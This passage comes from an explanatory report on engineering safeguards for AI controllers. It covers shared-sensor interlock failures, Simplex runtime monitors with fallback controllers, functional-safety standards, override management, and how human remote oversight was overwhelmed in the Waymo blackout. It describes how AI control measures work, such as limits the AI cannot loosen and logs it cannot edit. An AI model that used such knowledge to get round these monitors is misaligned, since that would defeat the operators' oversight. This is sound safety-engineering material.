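Now suppose that in 5% of cases the AI's command is dangerous because a sensor is faulty, and that the interlock reads the same sensor. In those cases the interlock does nothing, because the reading looks normal. The expected number becomes

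12 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.61 a year,

or one accident in about 20 months. The shared sensor makes accidents about 50 times as frequent and accounts for 98% of them.

An interlock that is ten times as reliable would barely help, because the accident rate would only fall to 0.60 a year. Giving the interlock its own sensor may well be cheaper, and if that cuts the shared cases from 5% to 0.1%, the rate falls to 0.024 a year, or one accident in about 42 years.

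The interlock is independent of the AI if it is no more likely to fail when the AI has just made a dangerous mistake than on any other demand. Its data sheet gives the average failure rate over all demands, but the designer needs the rate after such a mistake, which is about 1 in 20 in this example.

The AI and the interlock can also fail together because they use the same power supply, network or PLC, or because the same technician calibrated both gauges wrongly on one visit. Because copies of the same software share its design faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on protecting autonomous systems, recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. At the tank, a float switch would back up a pressure-based level gauge better than a second gauge of the same make.

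In December 2005, safeguards against overfilling a petrol tank failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, with no AI involved. The tank's gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling it, and the control room's high-level alarms relied on the same gauge. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people.

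The figure of 1 in 1,000 also depends on testing. Suppose hidden faults disable the interlock on average once in 500 years. If staff test it every year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the interlock is out of action for 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 of the time. If they test it every five years, that fraction rises to about 0.005.

Engineers normally use failures per demand to rate devices that have to act no more than about once a year. Twelve demands a year are too many and suggest that the AI is relying on the interlock as part of normal control. The utility should correct the AI's controller without waiting for an accident.

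### Switching to a simpler controller in time

An interlock usually blocks one action, while runtime assurance monitors the whole process and hands control to a simpler controller when necessary. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control of the equipment between them.

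The capable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

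The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away hasn't hit it yet, but can no longer avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the safe region therefore includes only the permitted conditions from which the backup can still keep the system within its limits.

For the utility's tank, the monitor can let a proposed command through if

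V − (d − p) × t − d × T − e ≥ V_min.

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the volume of water in the tank now.
- d is the highest demand the utility plans for, and p is the flow the pump would deliver under the proposed command.
- t is the time until the monitor's next check.
- T is the time the fallback needs to get its own pump delivering water. The formula assumes that no water enters the tank during this time.
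- e is the largest likely error in the volume reading.
- V_min is the volume the tank must never fall below.

As before, the 1,000-cubic-metre tank must keep 150, and demand during a large fire is 5 cubic metres a minute. Suppose the monitor checks every minute, the fallback needs 12 minutes and the reading may be wrong by 20 cubic metres. If the AI proposes to keep the pump off, p is zero, and the monitor can allow this only while the tank holds at least

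150 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 12 + 20 = 235 cubic metres.

The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at 23.5% full. If someone first had to drive 30 minutes to the station, T would be 42 minutes and the switching point would be 38.5%, leaving the AI almost no room below the PLC's usual start level of 40%. A faster fallback makes the town safer and gives the AI more freedom.

The fallback's pump must also keep up with demand. If it delivers only 4 cubic metres a minute during the fire, the tank keeps losing 1 cubic metre a minute after the switch. Switching earlier would make the tank last longer, but no switching point could protect the town if the fire lasted long enough.

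In operation, the process has five steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the tank would be at the next check.
3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still recover from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the pump. If not, the fallback takes over.
5. The fallback keeps control until the tank meets a separate condition for returning it.

Without the fifth step, control could switch between the AI and the fallback every minute and wear out the pump. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum "dwell time" to let the system settle under the fallback. At the tank, the fallback might keep control until the level has stayed above 40% for half an hour. After a second switch in one day, an operator should have to investigate before the AI gets control back.

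The calculation for a real network may be much harder. Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, which makes the monitor fast but often too cautious, or the monitor can simulate the recovery as it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that fall back on a stored safe plan if the live check takes too long. The utility needs a rule like this because the monitor cannot help if it is still calculating when the tank runs low.

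A stuck level gauge would defeat the monitor too. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible. For example, if flow meters show 50 cubic metres leaving the tank in ten minutes and none entering, the gauge's reading should have fallen by five percentage points. If it hasn't changed, the monitor should switch to a fallback that uses a different gauge.

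A major advantage of Simplex is that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time the supplier changes the AI. They still have to test the new version, since it may trigger the monitor far more often. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

Simplex works well for a tank because engineers can measure the level and predict how it will change. No comparable formula exists for an LLM agent that can send emails and place orders, so narrow credentials matter more there. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that LLMs and similar models should assist with perception and planning but never control equipment directly. The paper is a research agenda and does not test this idea, but the idea fits the security agencies' advice against letting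 LLMs make safety decisions.

### What the functional-safety standards cover

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, assumes that engineers write down what a system must do and then check that it does. Machine learning fits this poorly because much of a model's behaviour comes from data.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the formal title of TR 5469, appeared in January 2024 to help with this problem. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers and sets no requirements. It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. It also offers an example of how to classify AI by its role:

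| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A learned model that decides when to shut off the chlorine |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A model that looks for wear in the shut-off valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | An LLM that drafts shut-off logic for engineers to check |
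| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and too well separated to affect it | A demand forecast on a separate network |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards fully cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models probably fall into Class II or III. At levels A1 to C, the report describes no way to reduce the risk from Class III technology far enough. Engineers can use any class at level D, the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

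An AI does not qualify for level D just because an independent interlock limits it. TR 5469 gives an AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system as an example of level C. On a strict reading, the controller that issues 12 dangerous commands a year is level C, even though it is not part of the interlock.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this into requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for developing them, and conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). The comment period on a draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*) closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described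 the standard as under development, and no final version seems to have appeared since. A utility should therefore question any supplier that advertises a product as certified to the standard.

In the meantime, the safest reading of the existing work is to keep the protective function conventional and let the AI operate inside it.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built one of the best-known learned controllers in industry. At first it only recommended settings for cooling data centres, and staff carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly in several centres, under the supervision of operators.

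As ITWeb reported, the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms, which Google described as follows:

- The system continuously checked for breaches of the safety constraints.
- After a breach, control moved automatically to a neutral state.
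- The transfer was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
- The AI's actions had to pass one check in the cloud and another by the local control system, which had its own constraints.
- The cloud system and the plant stayed in constant communication.
- The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
- Conventional rules stood ready as a backup.
- Operators could override the AI at any time.

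The confidence estimate comes from the AI itself, so it may be wrong at the same time as the action. The local constraints and conventional rules protect much better, unless they rely on the same faulty sensors. Google did not publish enough detail to judge whether they share sensors with the AI.

Google reported that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months. It had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the savings. In a 2022 paper on cooling commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues from DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two sites. Jim Gao left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling and other industrial plant.

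There seem to be no public reports of a serious accident attributed to the original system, but there is also no public count of how often its safeguards activated. The case shows that a company can combine direct AI control with conventional limits and still save energy. It is a less useful guide for a waterworks, because Google owned the equipment and would have borne most of the harm from a failure.

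### False trips

A protective device can also act when nothing is wrong. If a faulty analyser shuts off all chlorine, untreated water may reach the town. This is why the safety system in the table above starts a conventional doser when it shuts off the AI's pump.

How many false trips are acceptable depends on what the device interrupts. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door that reopens for no reason, which is a minor annoyance, with a fighter aircraft that suddenly climbs. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", and then "prevent collisions". It makes sense to rank collision prevention last because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off, and one pilot said that a single false climb would probably lead them to do so.

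Using several sensors can help. Suppose each chlorine analyser misses 1 in 100 dangerous doses and causes one false trip in ten years. If either of two analysers can shut off the dose, the pair misses about 1 in 10,000 dangerous doses but causes two false trips in ten years. If two of three must agree before the dose is shut off, they miss about 3 in 10,000, and false trips become very rare. These figures hold only if the analysers fail independently.

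### Limits that are too tight for an emergency

Engineers usually set limits for normal operation. During a large fire, the town may need the pump to run at 100%, above the AI's range of 50% to 90%. After a main breaks and dirty water gets in, the water may need far more chlorine than usual. US rules let a utility exceed the normal chlorine limit for as long as it needs to deal with such contamination.

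TR 5469 warns that if limits are very tight, the AI's output follows the limiter and there is no point in having the AI.

A good solution is to prepare a second set of limits for emergencies. Auto GCAS has a normal mode and a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, and the pilot chooses between them. At the waterworks, an operator could select a fire mode that allows 100% pump speed but keeps the relief valve and overheating protection. The AI should not be able to select this mode, because it could then loosen its own limits in response to a false report of a fire.

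Some limits should not be relaxed in an emergency. A water main bursts at the same pressure whether or not there is a fire. Engineers should therefore separate limits based on what the equipment or the human body can withstand from those based only on what is usual.

### Managing overrides

Staff sometimes have to override a limit, for example to test a sensor or keep a pump running when its protection is faulty. They may then forget to restore it. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, staff had switched the fire pumps to manual start to protect divers from the intakes. When the platform caught fire, nobody could reach the controls to start the pumps, and 167 people died.

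Even a short lapse in an interlock's protection can add far more risk than the interlock's own faults. If the interlock from the earlier example is off for three days a year, it is unavailable for an extra 0.8% of the time. With 12 dangerous commands spread evenly over the year, the expected number of accidents per year rises from 0.012 to about 0.11, or about one every nine years.

A utility could use rules like these, with times that suit its own equipment:

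- **Authorisation:** The shift operator names the limit, the reason and the temporary protection, such as a colleague watching a second gauge. Someone who is not under pressure to keep the plant running approves it. In an emergency, the operator may act first and must call the approver within 15 minutes. The AI's account can neither request nor set an override.
- **Scope:** Each override covers one limit. While it lasts, the AI loses control of the equipment which that limit protects, unless the approver records a reason to let it continue.
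- **Time:** The override lasts at most four hours, with a warning 30 minutes before it ends. An extension needs a new approval.
- **Log:** A record that the AI cannot edit shows who asked, who approved, the reason, the start and end times, and every command sent in between.
- **Visibility:** The override stays on the main control screen, and the outgoing operator tells the next shift about it.
- **Restoration:** Staff test the limit after switching it back on, since a switch in the right position may still not work.

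Letting an override expire automatically can be dangerous. If this restores a faulty pump trip during a fire, the hydrants may run dry. For each limit, engineers should decide beforehand whether it returns automatically or stays off, with an alarm sounding, until someone decides. A chlorine limit can usually return automatically, but a trip on a pump that feeds the hydrants should probably stay off until a person restores it.

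Managers should also review the log every month. If operators repeatedly override the same limit, the limit may be wrong or its sensor may need replacing. Operators may also be using the override to avoid a slow procedure, in which case the utility should fix the procedure and keep the limit.

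## Sizing human oversight for the worst hour

Approvals, alarms and overrides all depend on somebody being free to respond. An owner who plans for ordinary days will hire only enough people to cover them. A storm or a power cut can then leave those few people responding to every pump, vehicle or caller at once. The best-documented case so far involves driverless taxis in San Francisco.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

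On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. The outage affected nearly a third of the city's customers, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis working in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. A car may also ask a remote assistant for a "confirmation check" before it crosses, according to Waymo's blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistant doesn't steer and that the car can reject the answer. Until an answer arrives, the car waits, sometimes in a traffic lane.

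The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The table combines the account Waymo (2026) submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) with the one the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) filed on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark | Company |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way of other crews | City |
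| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own sites have lost power | Company |
| About 3 p.m. | 911 dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for emergency crews | City |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume | Company |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 5:32 p.m. | Crews leave for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them | City |
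| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall | Company |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time | City |

The two accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo reported no notable issues in the first hours, but firefighters were moving one of its cars at 2:20 p.m. and dispatchers were calling about others from around 3 p.m.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The city had a similar problem in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with it only after the mayor sent a text message.

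The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them and held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city believes the true numbers are higher, because its staff were too busy to write everything down. It also concedes that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to the cars.

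### Counting stops, not cars

Waymo's fleet recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The CPUC defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. One car can have several, and the 829 cars in the area averaged about 1.9 each. Wang (2026) reports this correctly in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority and other public accounts mistakenly describe more than 1,500 stalled cars.

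Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo gave 62 by its own crews or tow trucks and two by emergency workers, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a car.

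Nobody has published how long the stops lasted, which matters more than how many there were, because a three-minute stop and a three-hour stop each add one to the count. Waymo declined to give the durations at a city hearing in March.

### A precaution that failed everywhere at once

Waymo introduced the confirmation check early on as a precaution and says it worked well in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called Waymo's problems during the blackout an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once.

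Each request for a check was reasonable by itself. If one signal fails on a quiet afternoon, a car waits a few seconds for an answer and barely affects traffic. But the blackout created the same uncertainty at every junction in a third of the city, so many cars requested checks at once, and a precaution designed for isolated cases left many of them stopped in the road.

The common advice that an uncertain AI agent should stop and escalate to a person has the same weakness. It works if a person is free to answer and the agent can wait without doing harm. On 20 December, neither was true for many of the cars. An owner who adopts the advice should ask how many agents could become uncertain for the same reason, and what each would be doing while it waited.

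The check may still have been useful. Waymo has not disclosed how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a check, or how often an assistant told a car to stay put. If assistants often prevented dangerous crossings, removing the check would reduce traffic jams but cause more crashes.

Assistants also make mistakes. One of Waymo's cars relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, according to federal crash investigators cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

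In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith doubts that a car deserves to be classified as highly automated if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also suspects, from what he has seen across the industry, that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. In the images from that Saturday, some cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could clear a car to move while another still blocked its way.

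### How a short queue becomes a long one

The numbers in this example are invented and are not Waymo's. Suppose 800 vehicles are driving in a blackout, and each meets a dark signal every five minutes and requests help at 20% of them. Together they make 32 requests a minute. If ten assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, they can handle only 10 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 22 every minute.

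Each vehicle meets 12 dark signals an hour, so at the start the requests come to

800 × 12 × 0.20 = 1,920 an hour.

The assistants can answer

10 × 60 = 600 an hour.

The queue levels off because a vehicle waiting for an answer makes no new requests. If D vehicles are still driving, they make D × 12 × 0.20 = 2.4D requests an hour. The queue stops growing when this equals the 600 vehicles an hour that the assistants release, at D = 250. The other 550 vehicles are stuck, each for 550 ÷ 600 of an hour, or 55 minutes.

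Most of the damage comes early. After *m* minutes, the number of stuck vehicles is about

550 × (1 − e^(−0.04*m*)).

That gives 100 vehicles after five minutes, 275 after about 17 minutes, and 500 after an hour, out of an eventual 550. A manager who needs 20 minutes to notice the problem and another 20 to get permission to act will be too late for most of them.

The manager should watch how many vehicles are waiting, because the count of incoming requests would also be misleading. It falls from 1,920 an hour to 600 as vehicles get stuck, which makes it look as if the surge is passing.

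The table shows what various changes would do if they were in place from the start.

| Change | Requests an hour at the start | Vehicles stuck | Time stuck per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,920 | 550 | 55 minutes |
| 20 assistants | 1,920 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 30 assistants | 1,920 | 50 | About 2 minutes |
| 400 vehicles | 960 | 150 | 15 minutes |
| Help requested at 10% of signals | 960 | 300 | 30 minutes |
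| Help requested at 5% of signals | 480 | About 10 | Just over 1 minute |

Cutting requests to 5% brings demand below capacity, so the lasting backlog disappears, though short queues will still form when several vehicles happen to request help at once. Cutting requests only to 10% leaves 300 vehicles stuck, because demand is still above 600.

A remedy works much less well once a queue has formed. If the company waits an hour and then raises its staff from 10 to 40, clearing the backlog takes about half an hour. If it cuts requests to 5% after an hour but the vehicles already in the queue still need individual answers, clearing it takes about two hours. The new rule should therefore also release the vehicles already waiting.

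The calculation leaves out much of what happens on a real street. Jammed vehicles reach fewer signals, which lowers demand, but stopped vehicles also block others and make things worse. Waymo has not published its request numbers or how many assistants were on duty that evening, so outsiders cannot use real figures in the formula.

### Six remedies and their risks

| Remedy | How it helps | What could go wrong |
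|---|---|---|
| Surge staff | More requests get an answer | The extra people arrive late, are out of practice or approve in a hurry |
| One decision for a whole area | A single answer replaces hundreds | A wrong answer is wrong at every junction |
| Pre-approved behaviour | The AI follows a tested rule and makes no request | The rule does not fit an unusual junction |
| Priority by danger | The most harmful stops end first | The AI does not know that it is blocking an ambulance |
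| A separate line for emergency crews | Crews do not compete with vehicles for attention | The person who answers cannot move the vehicle |
| Early reduction of service | Fewer vehicles can get stuck | Passengers lose their ride when they may need it most |

Surge staff are the most obvious remedy but probably the hardest to rely on in a large event. In the example, the company needs 32 assistants just to match demand, more than three times its normal team, and most of the damage happens within half an hour. People on call at home may also have lost power or internet. Staff in another region avoid that problem, but they need to know the local roads and rules.

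A single decision for a whole area reduces requests for remote help, because a power cut raises the same question at every dark signal. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. Its product manager, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that cars at dark signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Wang reported. The decision needs a boundary, an expiry time and exceptions, because a police officer may be directing traffic at one junction and a flashing signal at another means something different from a dark one. A second person should check the decision, because a mistake would affect the entire fleet.

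Pre-approved behaviour can also change what the AI does while it waits. If the 550 vehicles in the example had waited at the kerb, their passengers would have been annoyed but the ambulance would have got through. Similarly, a learned controller at a water utility could hold the pump at its last safe speed while it waits for approval, provided engineers have checked that this is harmless for as long as the wait could last.

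Answering urgent requests first delays the routine ones only slightly. If ten assistants each take a minute per request, one becomes free every six seconds on average, so an urgent request at the front of the queue would wait a few seconds. The difficulty is recognising which requests are urgent. Calls from dispatchers are an excellent way to find out, which is another reason to answer them.

A separate line for crews needs few people. The dispatchers' 31 calls came over about five hours, about one every ten minutes, so two or three dedicated staff could probably have answered nearly all of them immediately. But Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in the San Francisco Fire Department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even after a crew gets through to them, KQED reported. Crews then have to move it themselves.

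Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company paused service about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the invented example, nearly 490 vehicles would have been stuck by then. A pause also takes time to work because the cars are still on the road, and the city's reports peaked after the pause. An early sign of the shared cause, such as the first ten dark signals, is a better trigger than the queue that follows.

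Reducing the fleet early has drawbacks. People who cannot take a train in a blackout may need a taxi, and a company that pauses service at every power flicker will soon ignore its own trigger. Reducing the fleet in steps is a sensible compromise. In the example, the ten assistants can keep up with 250 vehicles. A water utility or a 911 centre cannot suspend its service, so it should instead reduce the work the AI creates for its staff, for example by moving quiet pumping stations to their fallback before a storm.

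An owner should usually start with pre-approved behaviour, a safe way to wait and the separate line, because these work from the first minute. The decision for a whole area comes next, and surge staff can handle whatever is left.

### Staffing figures and what regulators have done

The best public staffing figure comes from Waymo. On 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This is the number on shift, though some reports describe it as the total workforce. The figure doesn't show how many more could join within ten minutes, and Waymo could not tell the hearing how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their assistants intervene, and all refused to answer.

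On 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars from the CPUC as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the number, 1,593, three weeks later. The city still cannot see where the cars stopped, which it would need to know to plan ambulance routes.

Waymo now marks blackout regions and gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. It has also given its hotline staff more training, set up a system for ranking problems, and promised a line that is always open during large events, according to the Transportation Authority and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. These changes match the causes well, but there seems to be no public test of them in a blackout of the same size.

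California has also tightened its rules. The California DMV announced in April, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), that companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require reports of immobilised vehicles. The department can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, and local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone.

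The power to limit fleet size matters most for peak load because it lets a regulator tie the number of vehicles to the help available. The city had asked for something similar in February, namely emergency plans and exercises that scale with the fleet. In July, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on Independence Day, the mayor asked the state for standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

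The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has been less demanding. In August, it approved Waymo's expansion into more of California after asking the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but does not address the city's request for emergency plans. The proceeding remains open.

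State lawmakers also passed SB 1246 and sent it to the governor. The bill would make companies tell local authorities where their autonomous vehicles are during a system-wide failure, and would penalise them if a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

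Lawmakers would do better to limit how long a vehicle may block a road than to fix a ratio of assistants to vehicles, because companies could meet the limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars. The right ratio depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes. In the example, 800 vehicles need 32 assistants if they request help at 20% of signals, but only 8 if they request it at 5%.

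A storm on 18 November 2026 partly tested early fleet reduction. Waymo had cut its fleet beforehand in response to the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused service at around 11 a.m. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The smaller fleet probably limited the damage, but no published figures show by how much. The blackout fix would not have helped, because a flooded street is a different problem from a dark signal.

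### Alarm floods in control rooms

Control rooms had this problem long before AI. When a large main bursts, pressure falls at dozens of points, pumps trip, tanks start to empty, and each event sets off its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Two widely used guides give benchmarks for it: the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2, and Publication 191 from EEMUA, a British association of industrial companies.

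| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1, as a long-run average | Very likely acceptable |
| 2, as a long-run average | About the most an operator can manage |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood, which should occupy less than about 1% of the time |
| More than 100, after a major upset | Excessive, and operators will probably stop using the alarms |

These numbers come mostly from industrial experience, so 10 is an approximate boundary, but accidents support the general point. In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Investigators found that the plant had too many alarms and had ranked them poorly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and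 operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

In a 1998 study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bransby and Jenkinson found that operators often accepted alarms during an upset without having time to read them. The plant's log would still show each alarm as acknowledged, and a reviewer could easily mistake those acknowledgements for oversight.

An AI adds to this load if it sends its own warnings and approval requests to the same person. Suppose a burst main causes 40 alarms in ten minutes and the AI proposes 12 changes. If an alarm takes 30 seconds and a proposal two minutes, the operator has

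40 × 0.5 + 12 × 2 = 44 minutes

of work to do in ten. The alarm system's supplier and the AI's supplier may each have tested their own product and found the load bearable. The owner has to add the two together.

Some of the remedies for stuck taxis work here too. Engineers can group alarms by cause, so that one message about the burst main replaces 40 about its effects. They can also rank alarms by how soon somebody must act, and remove any that require no action. The AI can hold less urgent proposals until the next day.

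Grouping alarms carries a serious risk, because a second fault may go unnoticed among the alarms from the first. If a chlorine alarm sounds during the burst, the operator should still see it separately. Helping to sort alarms is a promising use for AI, but the list of alarms that no software may hide should be fixed beforehand, and the AI should have no way to change it.

### Testing the worst hour

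An owner can find out whether its staff would cope by simulating the peak with real people. Simulated emergencies for the AI alone are not enough, since on 20 December the weak point was the human side. A test for the taxi company might run like this:

1. Choose an event that affects everything at once, such as a blackout on a rainy Saturday evening, and assume that two of the ten assistants are absent.
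2. Calculate the requests it would cause, using the largest fleet the company plans to run within a year.
3. Send simulated requests at that rate to the staff on duty, with their usual screens and no warning. Continue for at least two hours, because tired people make different mistakes.
4. Include some requests where the right answer is no, to see whether staff start to approve everything.
5. Have real dispatchers call the hotline during the busiest part and ask for a vehicle to be moved.
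6. Halfway through, cut the connection to one assistance centre.

The company should set the pass marks before the test. For example, it might require that emergency crews wait no more than 30 seconds to reach someone who can act, that no vehicle block a lane for more than two minutes, and that staff refuse at least 95% of the dangerous requests. Testers should plant at least 100 dangerous requests so that the refusal rate is meaningful.

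A water utility can run the same kind of test with a simulated burst main, its real alarm list and the AI's real proposals. If the utility has only two operators, someone else must watch the actual plant during the test. A tabletop discussion is cheaper and will expose missing phone numbers and unclear authority, but it cannot show how fast a queue grows.

Yearly averages are almost useless for judging the result. Suppose the taxi company normally gets 20 requests an hour and each takes one minute, but a three-hour blackout adds 1,800 requests that take 55 minutes each. The average for the year rises from 1 minute to about 1.5, and 99% of requests still take only a minute, so a regulator who saw those two figures would have no reason to worry.

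The owner should record these instead, in tests and in real events:

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Number waiting, minute by minute | Whether staff are falling behind |
| Longest wait in the busiest hour | What the worst-affected people went through |
| Where each vehicle waited, and for how long | Whether waiting did any harm |
| Share of requests with the same cause | Whether one decision could have replaced many |
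| Time from the first sign of trouble to the first remedy | Whether managers acted soon enough |
| Wrong answers, compared with how busy staff were | Whether the human check still works under pressure |
| Time until emergency crews reach someone who can act | Whether the separate line does its job |

The owner should repeat the test before the system grows and after any change to the AI's requests. At a 5% request rate, the ten assistants in the example can just about keep up with 1,000 vehicles. At 1,100, the backlog returns, and about 100 vehicles are stuck for ten minutes each.

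## Emergency instructions to machines and to the public

In the San Francisco blackout, 911 dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Once a dispatcher gets through, the order also has to be clear enough to carry out. "Get your cars out of here" doesn't specify which streets to clear, which way the cars should go or when they may return. A human driver can look around and guess, but a remote assistant often can't, because they are in another city and have hundreds of cars to think about.

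### What a usable order contains

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), one of the few laws on emergency instructions to machines, lets emergency officials send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The table compares the law's requirements with a fuller example order for a gas leak.

| Part of the order | Example | What AB 1777 requires |
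|---|---|---|
| Issuer and authority | The fire captain in command at the scene | An emergency official, broadly defined |
| Area | The four streets around the leak, with coordinates | An address, junction, coordinates or other customary description |
| Action | Leave by the north side and do not enter | "Leave or avoid" the area |
| Start | 2:05 p.m., immediately | No start time, but the company must act within two minutes |
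| Expiry | 4:05 p.m. unless extended | An initial duration, which an official can extend |
| Priority | Danger to life | Nothing |
| Proof of authenticity | A digital signature from the fire department | Nothing |
| Acknowledgement | Receipt within 30 seconds, then a count of cars still inside | Nothing |

Each order also needs a number, so that the company can tell a repeated message from a new one and know which order a cancellation refers to.

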